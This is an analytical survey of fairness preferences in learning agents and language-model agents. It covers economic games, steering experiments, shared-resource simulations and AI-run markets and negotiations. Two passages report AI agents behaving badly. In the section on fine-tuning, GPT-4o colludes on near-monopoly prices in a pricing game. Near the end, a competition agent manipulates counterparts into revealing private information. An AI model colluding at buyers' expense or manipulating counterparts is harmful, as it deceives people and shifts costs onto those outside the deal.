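In the Coins world, each coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but an agent loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Fifteen out of 16 coins are green. If each agent takes only its own colour, then from every 16 coins the green agent earns 15 and the red agent earns 1. If red also takes k green coins, green earns 15 − 3k and red earns 1 + k. They are equal when k = 3.5, and each earns 4.5. Complete equality therefore reduces the pair's total from 16 to 9, a loss of 44%.

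In Harvest, inequity-averse agents had the lowest Gini coefficient but poor returns. A group can be equal because nobody has much, so inequality measures are of little use without the returns. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did not learn to cooperate, contrary to Hughes and colleagues' results. Kim and Sycara used fewer agents, fixed starting positions and a different learning algorithm, and the formula they give for inequity aversion does not smooth rewards over time. They did not test which of these differences mattered. The conflicting results suggest that inequity aversion does not lead every kind of learner to cooperate.

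### When fair agents meet selfish ones

In most of these simulations, all the agents used the same method. An agent that works for one principal will also meet agents built by others, which may exploit it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when most or all of the group had it.

In the earlier public goods example, a single free rider ended cooperation. If the three contributors feel guilt but no envy, with a beta of 0.8 and an alpha of 0, they keep paying in while the free rider collects $25. Each values withdrawing at only 14.7, which is less than the $15 they get by paying in. Envy would protect them from exploitation, but it would also end the cooperation.

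GPT-4o's lopsided trades and the favours that people did for Gal and colleagues' agent suggest that people and machines can each exploit the other. An agent that only makes generous offers is especially exposed because it receives no offers that it could refuse. This may be why artificial receivers did more than artificial proposers to spread fairness in the hybrid populations mentioned in the first section. Those populations were simulated, however, so they do not show how quickly real people would learn to exploit a fair machine.

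*Punishment* is one of several remedies researchers have tried. It worked in Harvest even with a single punisher, but it was wasteful, and Demir and colleagues' simulations show that agents can punish the wrong target. Koster and colleagues' allocator used a less wasteful form with real people, temporarily reducing a player's share without destroying any resources.

*Reputation* lets agents treat others according to their past behavior. De Jong and colleagues cite several simulations in which it increased cooperation. It can also make punishment worthwhile, because an agent known to punish may not have to do it often. But an agent that can easily return under a new name can escape a bad reputation.

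*Choice of partner*, which lets an agent stop dealing with anyone who exploits it, has also increased cooperation in simulations that de Jong and colleagues cite. Its effect depends on how easily the exploiter can find someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 4 each per round and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 6. If every victim leaves after one round but a new one is always available, the defector keeps getting 6 and has no reason to change. If finding each new victim takes a round in which the defector gets nothing, its average falls to 3 per round, less than the 4 it would get from mutual cooperation.

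Gifts and contracts change the payoffs themselves. Agents can share rewards with those who help them, or agree in advance to give up some of their reward if they behave in ways a contract defines as uncooperative. Kim and Sycara object that gifts in these simulations are often only training signals, so an agent that cleans the river all day may still end up with no apples. Contracts avoid this if they actually transfer rewards between agents, but someone then has to define cooperation and enforce the transfers.

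## Language models tested in the economic games

The learning agents in the last section valued fairness because a designer had written it into their utility. Language models have no such formula. Developers train them to predict text and then to be helpful and harmless, so any preference for equal shares is a by-product. Researchers test for this preference by describing a game in a prompt, asking for a decision, and repeating this in fresh conversations. Most of these tests cover only a model's own apparent preferences. A few also cover how the model expects others to act, which matters for an agent that has to predict people.

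### GPT-4o compared with people

In the dictator game, language models tend to give more than people do. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 units to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) in three games that Van Leeuwen and Alger had run with 112 people. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before deciding. In the trust game, an investor can hand over money, which then grows, and a trustee either returns part of it or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers either a 50/50 split or one unequal split, and if the other player refuses, they each get 10. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and GPT-4o played each set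 50 times with no memory of earlier games.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as first player | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperate after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperate after the other defected | 6% | 2% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% |
| Return money in the trust game | 33% | 95% |
| Offer an even split | 51% | 96% |
| Accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and changing the payoffs hardly affected its choices. In the trust game, between 18% and 62% of people invested, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o invested at least 94% of the time in every version.

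In the last row, GPT-4o matches people's average acceptance rate but responds differently as the splits become less equal. People's acceptance fell gradually, from 96% for a 60/40 split to 81% for 85/15. GPT-4o's fell sharply, from 96% at 80/20 to 54% at 85/15. Judged only on average acceptance, GPT-4o would have seemed humanlike.

Lu and colleagues also asked for predictions about the other participant's behaviour, without saying whether the participant was a person. People expected others to behave roughly as they did themselves. GPT-4o cooperated as first player 97% of the time but predicted that others would do so 53% of the time, which was closer to the human rate of 30%. Its predictions about refusals were less accurate. It estimated that an 85/15 offer would succeed 36% of the time, but people accepted it 81% of the time.

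Those predictions make GPT-4o's even offers hard to interpret. At the 36% acceptance rate it predicted, an 85/15 offer earns the proposer 37 on average, so a selfish proposer who expected that rate would offer half. At the human acceptance rate, the same offer would earn about 71. In the other five versions, GPT-4o's estimates imply average earnings of between 46 and 53 from the unequal offer, so offering half would reduce its expected earnings by little or nothing.

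The trustee's decision is better evidence of a preference, because nobody can punish a trustee who keeps the money. In one version, returning money left both players with 50, while keeping it gave the trustee 80 and the investor 20. GPT-4o returned the money 86% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

Lu and colleagues summarised the choices by fitting the inequity-aversion formula to them. They added one term to the formula, kappa (κ), which is the weight a player puts on what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy.

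| Parameter | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (dislike of being behind) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Beta (dislike of being ahead) | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Kappa (acting as if everyone did the same) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator with a beta above 0.5 gives half, so GPT-4o's value fits its generous play. Lu and colleagues present the numbers as a description of the choices and do not claim to have found the language model's real preferences. That caution is justified, since a program that cooperated regardless of the payoffs would also get a high beta.

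In the same tests, two small reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed near-zero cooperation in every role except ultimatum responder, where they accepted what they were offered, as a selfish player would. So some of one company's models cooperated more than people did and others less, and a principal who switches between them may replace an overgenerous delegate with a selfish one.

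### Agents with instructions to be greedy

A principal can also ask an agent to take a particular attitude. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games to test how well models follow such instructions. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings of proposer and responder. They combined each pairing with five ways of reasoning and played each combination ten times with each of six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

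Unlike in the usual game, the players had up to five rounds to divide $10. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer made another, and both got nothing only if the responder refused all five. Refusing in the first four rounds didn't forfeit any money, so it doesn't show that a responder would give up money to avoid an unfair split.

Yadav and colleagues set the study's "human norms" by judgement, drawing on earlier literature. A greedy proposer should keep at least 70%, a fair one exactly 50% and a selfless one at most 30%. The scores measure how far the agents were from these targets, so a low score for an opening offer means that the agent played its assigned part well, not that it behaved like a typical person, since people offer about 40% on average.

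The agents almost always chose a strategy that matched their instructions. Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and fair ones with a fair strategy in 848 of 900. Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy proposers ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperative behaviour keeps the models from taking more, though they did not test models without that training. Bargaining could also produce this result, because a greedy proposer who meets resistance has to concede something.

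The study gives only weak support for its best-known claim, that agents behave closer to the norms when they use "theory of mind" reasoning, in which they first work out their own or the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, proposers' opening offers were about 16 cents closer to the target when the agent thought about the other player, but they were also 14 cents closer when it did no explicit reasoning. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of the ten games in each combination, seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning method were no longer significant, while the effects of the assigned attitude mostly remained so.

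An October 2026 revision also withdrew two findings. The original version had reported that greedy agents came closer to the norms when they departed from greedy strategies, but its analysis compared real games with combinations that never occurred, such as greedy agents making generous opening offers.

The revised paper adds a smaller test of four newer models, with ten games per condition. The table shows the greedy proposer's average share of completed deals when the agents were not told how to reason.

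| Model | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 83% | 67% |

In tests by Yadav and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 always opened by asking for at least $7, which met the greedy target. Selfless responders accepted its request for about 90% at once. With fair and greedy responders, the games lasted 4.9 to 5 rounds on average, and the even split came at or near the last one. Yadav and colleagues describe the model as proposing an even split to these responders despite its instructions, but their results suggest that it did so only after asking for more.

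A greedy bargainer that expected a firm opponent would also play this way. It would ask for more while it could be refused without losing anything, and give way when the next refusal would leave it with nothing. The even splits are therefore better evidence that Opus 4.8 could predict refusals, or respond to them, than that it preferred equality strongly enough to override its instructions. The other two large models also opened greedily and settled at about half.

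Games were stranger when agents were told to be selfless. In all ten games between two selfless copies of Opus 4.8 without reasoning instructions, the proposer offered the whole $10, and the responder refused it four times before accepting in the last round. The scoring counts these refusals as well aligned because a selfless responder is supposed to turn down offers that favour it. GPT-5.4 nano had a more basic problem. In three of ten games between a selfless proposer and a greedy responder, the responder accepted a split that gave it nothing, and the other seven games ended without a deal.

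### Paying to punish an unfair dictator

A bystander who spends points to punish somebody else's unfairness gains nothing from it, so the decision tests a preference for fairness more directly than refusing an offer does. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each player watched a dictator divide 30 points with someone else. The player had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero.

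People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The language models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped between an equal split and a 16/14 split, then stayed nearly flat up to 20/10. They also responded less to the cost. In a statistical model that predicted each decision, cost accounted for 31% of what the model explained for people and between 11% and 28% for the language models. The two reasoning models were closer to people in how they responded to cost. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

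Inequity aversion does not predict such a jump. Suppose an observer must give up 3 points to punish and does not mind being ahead (beta = 0). After an equal split, punishing is worthwhile under the formula only if alpha is above 3. The threshold falls to 2 after a 16/14 split and to about 0.9 after 20/10. A population with varied alphas would therefore punish a little more at each step, as people did. The models' behaviour looks more like a rule of punishing any unequal split.

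A bargaining agent with this rule would be poorly suited to represent a principal, because it might spend most of the principal's money to punish a trivial inequality between two other parties.

The results for o3-mini also show how poorly a model's play in one game predicts its play in another. It played like a selfish agent in Lu and colleagues' games. A selfish agent never pays to punish, but o3-mini did so more often than people in Liu and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may come from Liu and colleagues' procedure, which asked players to rate their emotions before deciding. In a second study, they found that asking for these ratings increased punishment, by about as much for o3-mini as for people and by more for the other three models.

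Liu and colleagues interpret the link between reported emotion and punishment as evidence that language models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written that it has a strongly negative reaction, punishing the dictator is the natural continuation of the text. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a question that a designer adds only to gather information can change what an agent does.

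### Training a model on a stated utility function

Lu and colleagues wanted agents whose choices follow from preferences that a designer can write down. They first tried a simpler method, adding a line to the prompt that described GPT-4o as either self-interested or moral. This changed its average behaviour but did not solve the problems they had found, so they turned to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples.

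They made the examples by calculation. For many sets of payoffs, they worked out the best strategy under a utility function and wrote out the reasoning that leads to it. One version of GPT-4o learned from a purely selfish function. The other learned from a "moral" one, which in its simplest form is

utility = (1 − κ) × payoff given what the other is expected to do + κ × payoff if the other did the same as oneself.

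Both versions then played more consistently than the original and closer to the preferences they had learned.

This morality does not favor equal shares. If everyone offers 80/20 and everyone accepts, a player who is proposer half the time and responder the other half earns 50 on average, the same as if every split were even. The moral term therefore does not penalize the unequal offer, and Lu and colleagues confirm that a player with this morality would both make and accept it. A designer who wants an agent to avoid unequal splits needs a different formula.

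They also tested whether the training carried over to a pricing game between two sellers. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to those of a monopoly. The selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least. With a prompt that stressed competition, the selfish version charged the price that theory predicts for selfish competitors, the original charged slightly more, and the moral version charged much less.

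So the model that cooperated most in the laboratory games also cooperated most readily with a rival at the buyers' expense. Each of the three games has only two players, so kindness to the other player harms nobody else. In a market, kindness to a rival can harm buyers, so a test of fairness for market agents should also measure the effects on people outside the deal.

### Changing a model from the inside

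Unlike fine-tuning, which changes a model permanently, steering changes it only while it answers. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce the next word. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies generous or selfish choices, then strengthen or weaken the pattern without changing the prompt.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared this with prompting in a study from September 2026. They used Llama-3.3-70B, with 40 agents as ultimatum responders who received offers of 10 to 100 out of 100 tokens. One of their methods trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations that precede acceptance from those that precede refusal. This gives a direction, and steering adds some of it at one stage of the computation:

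new activations = old activations + λ × direction.

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into thousands of features. Researchers can turn each feature up or down, and each has a label, such as "formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations".

Without any intervention, the agents began to accept when offers exceeded about 30. The results of the main interventions were:

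| Method | Offers accepted from about |
|---|---|
| Instruction to be altruistic | 10 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, with varying shares of acceptances | 10 to 40 |
| Steering with the probe | 30 to 60 |

Steering had no clear advantage over good prompting in this game. It had a larger advantage in a lottery, where agents chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a prize. Describing an agent as "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the certain 50 even if it won. Steering changed the agents' choices gradually. A designer who wants a specific acceptance threshold might therefore prefer a probe, though a prompt with several examples is worth trying first.

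Fan and colleagues call acceptance "altruism", which is misleading because a selfish responder also accepts every positive offer. At the other end of the range, a responder with a threshold of 60 refuses equal splits, which very few people do.

Zhang and colleagues used dictator choices to define their direction, and got a different result for responders. They compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations under two prompts that differed only in whether one word described the decision-maker as generous or selfish. The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. They then took the 2,048 features that differed most, a tiny fraction of the total, and swapped their values between the two conditions. The model's giving moved strongly towards that of the other condition even though the prompt stayed the same, so these features influence the decision.

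They then combined 655 of the features into one direction and applied it to other games with a neutral prompt. Steering towards generosity raised dictator gifts, ultimatum offers and contributions to a public good. In the trust game, it raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering the other way reduced it to 2.8%. Answers to three reasoning puzzles with numerical solutions hardly changed, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply raise or lower every number the model gives.

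The same steering also made responders demand a higher minimum. This fits a concern for equal shares better than pure kindness, which should have made responders easier to satisfy. An agent that cares about equal shares gives more when it has the power and insists on more when it does not. The labels partly support this, since some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal", though others promoted "zero" and "minimal".

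Most of the effect came from features that are relatively active when the model works through problems in several steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may be connected with deliberation in this model. Models that deliberate more are not necessarily fairer, though, since o3-mini and o4-mini played selfishly.

Steering has not yet made these agents humanlike. Zhang and colleagues could presumably steer their model until it gave 28% on average, but people do not cluster around 28%. A mixture of agents would come closer. If steering made 36% of the agents give nothing, which is the human share, and the others kept their default of 46.4%, the average would be 29.7%. Similarly, one could give each of Fan and colleagues' responders its own λ, chosen to reproduce the spread of human thresholds, although Fan and colleagues report no human data for their ultimatum game. Both populations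 would match people because they had been fitted to human data, so the real test would be whether they also matched people in a game not used for the fitting.

Steering models with emotions is a partial test of whether a change in conditions moves them in the same direction as people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness in several models before a dictator game. Models that reason before answering then gave more, as people do when sad. The other models reacted weakly and inconsistently.

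### Fisheries and other shared stocks

Steering can make a model contribute more to a common fund, but preserving a shared stock also requires foresight. GovSim, a test that Piatti, Jin and colleagues published in 2024, made this clear. In its fishery scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Starting from a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons every month without depleting the stock. If each catches 15 tons, the remaining 25 tons grow back to only 50, and trying to catch 15 tons each again would empty the lake.

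Most models of the time emptied the stock, and even the best kept it alive in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication helped, as it did with Ostrom's students, and so did a prompt that spelled out what would happen if everyone caught more than a certain amount. That prompt adds the same consideration as Lu and colleagues' moral term, and it works here because the harm comes from everyone doing the same thing. Its success also suggests that many agents had failed to foresee the consequences, a problem that a preference for equality would not fix.

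By 2026, some groups were doing better. In the experiment with a $120 pool described in the first section, groups whose members had equal power kept the stock near its capacity. The two tests differ in their models and rules, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. Newer models are not always more cooperative. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues whose title reports that reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games". A reasoning model may be better at predicting a collapse and also better at inferring that its restraint benefits the others.

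The fish stock can survive even when the agents share the catch unequally. If one agent takes 30 tons a month from a full lake and the other four take 5 each, the total is still 50 tons and the fish recover every time. A report on such a test should therefore give each agent's share as well as the total catch and how long the stock lasted.

### What a game can reveal about a language model

The ultimatum game has been famous since the 1980s, and descriptions of it, with typical results, are probably in every large model's training data. A model that offers half may be repeating what it has read. Fan and colleagues found that the most active features in Llama-3.3-70B during their ultimatum game included ones labelled "game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition" and "descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". Another language model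 wrote these labels, and they may be imprecise, but they suggest that Llama-3.3-70B processed the prompt as an experiment. An agent that recognises an experiment may behave differently in a real negotiation, such as one over the price of a used bicycle.

Even splits could also come from a habit of answering "half" whenever a prompt asks for a division, without any judgement about fairness. Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46% in the dictator game, where it could get nothing back, yet invested only 16% in the trust game, where it might have got something back. Generosity alone would not produce that pattern. The habit would explain the dictator result. People are also inconsistent across games, so the mismatch raises suspicion but doesn't prove that the model splits by habit.

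Changing the payoffs can separate habit from judgement. Zhang and colleagues included dictator games in which each unit given was worth a quarter of a unit or four units to the recipient. For a dictator with 100 units, three simple rules then give different answers:

| Value to the recipient of each unit given | Habit of giving half | Equal final payoffs | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
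| 1 | 50 | 50 | Any amount |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

In the ordinary game (the middle row), an even split fits all three rules. In the other two versions, an agent that aims for equality should give more when giving is inefficient, and one that aims for a high total should give less. Zhang and colleagues used these versions to test steering, and it changed giving in the expected direction in both. The same design would show which rule a model follows by default.

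Smaller changes help too. *Sparks of Rationality* varied the dictator's sum from $5 to $15, allowed only whole dollars and used several wordings of the instructions. With $7, for example, the model can't split the money evenly and has to decide who gets the extra dollar. Lu and colleagues changed the value of each point from 50 cents to $5,000 and found no effect on GPT-4o. People are much less likely to refuse an offer when real stakes are that large, so GPT-4o also differs from people in this respect, although its money was imaginary in every version.

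A *disguised story* keeps a game's payoffs but removes its familiar labels. The ultimatum game could become a dispute between two caterers over a cancelled booking, in which one proposes how to share the deposit and the client keeps it if the other refuses. If a model offers half in the textbook version and a tenth in the story, its textbook answer does not show how it would behave as an agent. The comparison works best with several stories, because any single story brings in its own norms. Lu and colleagues did something similar with their fine-tuned agents, using a pricing game to test preferences from the laboratory games in a setting that looks very different.

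*Restricted alternatives* test whether a model considers what else the proposer could have done. The human benchmark is the Zurich experiment, which paired the same 8/2 offer with four different alternatives. People refused the offer most often when the alternative was an even split. A model that refuses 8/2 equally often in all four versions is comparing only payoffs. Liu and colleagues found threshold-like punishment, which makes this a real possibility. A test on models would need numbers other than 8/2 and 5/5, because the original results have been in print since 2003 and may be in the training data.

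Testing for *unequal need* requires a control. If a prompt mentions that the other player is poor, a model may give more just because the detail stands out. The researchers could therefore write another version that mentions an irrelevant difference instead, such as the other player's height. The model would count as sensitive to need only if it responded more to poverty than to height. The Maastricht survey provides a weak human comparison.

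*Repeated draws* from one model show how much its answers vary, but they are not equivalent to a sample of different people. In Lu and colleagues' data, 51% of human proposals and 96% of GPT-4o's were even splits, although GPT-4o ran at its default level of randomness. The noise parameter in their fitted model was 7.2 for people and 1.8 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's choices were much more predictable. Even a model that proposed even splits 51% of the time would not necessarily resemble the human group, because the group may consist of some people who always offer half and others who never do, while the model might make each choice independently. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to give each simulated person a lasting identity and have it play several games, as Blanco and colleagues did with their students.

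Asking a model to explain its choice is a poor substitute for these checks. Yadav and colleagues had three people judge whether agents' written reasoning fitted their assigned attitudes. The judges agreed fairly well on whether an offer followed from the reasoning, but much less on whether the reasoning was greedy, fair or selfless. When GPT-4o judged the responders' attitudes, its judgements were almost unrelated to the human ones. It tended to approve of reasoning that ended in a suitable decision, even when the earlier steps did not make sense.

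## Negotiations and markets run by AI agents

The language models in the last section mostly played for imaginary money and represented nobody. Agents have since bargained for real principals. In two experiments at Anthropic, the principals had to hand over whatever their agents had traded away.

### Four copies of one market

In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market for a week in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding the value of what they had sold and subtracting the value of what they had bought. The agents posted listings,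 haggled and closed deals in a chat channel, and could not consult the people they represented once trading began.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods. Participants did not know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had answered a survey.

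The same items were for sale in each market, so Anthropic could estimate how much the model affected their prices. The table compares Opus with Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Result | With Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
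| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The average price was $20.05, so each price difference is about an eighth of a typical sale. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so at these rates a participant represented by the weaker model would end up about $14 worse off. Some of the difference may come from finding better opportunities rather than haggling, since the agents chose whom to deal with.

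Participants' instructions about bargaining style mattered much less. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What an average of 4 can hide

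Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so the fairest rating was 4, which meant that the deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* wrongly presents an average of 4 as a sign that the agents struggled to get good deals.

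An average of 4 is less reassuring, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller. If half the deals score 1 and half score 7, the average is 4 even though every deal is as unfair as the scale allows.

Averaging fairness ratings across sales and purchases could also hide a stronger model's advantage. If an Opus agent sold at high prices and bought at low ones, people might rate its sales 3 (unfair to the buyer) and its purchases 5 (unfair to the seller), for an average of 4. A Haiku agent that sold at low prices and bought at high ones could get the reverse ratings and also average 4. To detect the difference, researchers would have to report sales and purchases separately, or calculate how far each rating is from 4. They could also ask people whether a deal was unfair to them, since someone whose agent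 did badly at both selling and buying would then give consistently poor ratings.

To judge whether a price is fair, people also need something to compare it with. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may think this fair until they learn that another agent could have got $65. The participants did see their results from all four markets before ranking them, but they did not see which model had produced each result. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

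The ranking is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate preference. The participants may also have cared more about what they bought than about a few dollars. People might well notice a larger loss, such as $3,000 on a car.

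The sample limits the other results too. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they were trading with colleagues they would see again. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Every agent was a version of Claude, and none represented a business. The experiment had no comparison market in which participants haggled for themselves, so it cannot show whether the agents did better or worse than the people they represented would have. Everyone had Opus in the real market, so nobody lost money by having a weaker model.

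### A book for everyone

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part.

The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of books in the same order as their principals did, or about 27 pairs per agent, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing.

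Clubic reports that half of the agents had instructions to be "ruthless". The other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book, which gave them a simple fairness preference, a concern for anyone who might end up with nothing. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

The principals of cooperative agents gave up little on average, since ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points more. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points more than those running on Haiku, so the choice of model made six times as much difference as the choice of instruction. When Anthropic re-ran each office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model again mattered more.

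The 0.02-point loss is the agents' own estimate, because the score came from Claude's ranking of the books for each person. If the agents were right about 61% of the pairs they traded, a principal whose agent accepted a lower-ranked book would have preferred that book about four times in ten. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents did not know about their principals, so a longer conversation might have helped the participants more than a tougher agent.

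Cooperating may require a larger sacrifice in other markets. The participants were exchanging books they had already decided to give away, and many would presumably have been content with any of several books. When an agent bargains over the price of a house, each concession costs its principal money.

### Does it pay to be nice?

An agent's instructions can matter more when people take time to refine them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition run by MIT researchers, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. They could test their agents against others and revise the instructions before the final round. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in their performance came from the instructions.

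The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so whatever one gained, the other lost. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These negotiations covered several issues, so the agents could create value by conceding on whatever mattered less to them. For example, a tenant who needs to move in quickly might agree to a longer lease if the landlord cares more about its length than its starting date.

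Vaccaro and colleagues measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two created together, and what impression each left on its counterpart. They then had another language model score every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). One of the researchers checked some scores by hand.

| Result | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
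|---|---|---|
| Frequency of deals | Higher | No significant difference |
| Value claimed, when they reached a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Value created, when they reached a deal | No significant difference | Lower |
| Counterpart's impression | Better | No significant difference |

In the negotiations with several issues, warmer agents claimed more value overall, despite claiming less per deal, because they reached deals more often. For example, if a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points from each, it averages 40 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 60 points from each averages 36.

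Warm agents may have averaged less value per deal without giving more away. When a negotiation leaves little to gain, a cold agent may walk away while a warm one settles for a few points. These extra deals lower the warm agent's average even if it does as well as the cold agent in all the others. The entrants also chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm ones may have written better instructions in other ways.

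An agent can be warm without being fair, for example by thanking its counterpart while taking most of the gains. But warmth and fairness can have a similar effect on whether the other side agrees. The agent with the best combined results prepared privately before each negotiation by working out its goals, when it should walk away, and what the other side was likely to want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. The agent that claimed the most value manipulated its counterparts into revealing private information, and they ranked it among the worst 4%.

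These impressions came from language models. In a separate part of the competition, people also negotiated with the agents and rated them. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A designer could use language models to identify agents that people are likely to resent, but would still need to test the agents with people.

### An arbiter that splits the difference

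Instead of relying on an agent's instructions, a designer can take the price out of its hands. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which agents search for products and exchange information, but ordinary code sets the price. The buyer's side submits the most it will pay and the seller's side submits the least it will accept. Neither sees the other's limit. If a deal is possible, the arbiter chooses the price that maximises

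(U − price) × (price − S),

where S is the seller's limit and U is the buyer's limit or the catalogue price, whichever is lower. This is the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who care only about money, and it always selects the midpoint between U and S.

In Cognizant's example, a travel company will accept as little as $910 for a trip it lists at $1,050, and the customer will pay up to $1,000. The arbiter sets the price at $955, so each side does $45 better than its limit. The customer can then approve or decline the offer.

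The egalitarian rule would select the same price, so agents following these two rules would not clash over price as they did over computer time. They could still clash over dates or cancellation terms, which the arbiter ignores. People might also disagree that the midpoint is fair. A customer with a limit of $940 would pay $925 for the same trip, $30 less than the customer in the example. The arbiter charges people more if they are willing to pay more, whether they are rich or desperate to travel.

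The more serious problem is that the arbiter has to trust each side to report its limit truthfully. A buyer lowers the price by 50 cents for every dollar it understates its limit, as long as a deal is still possible. The table shows what happens if either side in the example exaggerates by $80.

| Buyer reports | Seller reports | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (true) | $910 (true) | $955 | $45 | $45 |
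| $920 | $910 (true) | $915 | $85 | $5 |
| $1,000 (true) | $990 | $995 | $5 | $85 |
| $920 | $990 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

Each side gains by lying if the other is honest, but if both lie this much, they lose a deal that would have benefited both. If each knew the other's true limit, they would effectively be playing the Nash demand game, in which any price from $910 to $1,000 can be an equilibrium.

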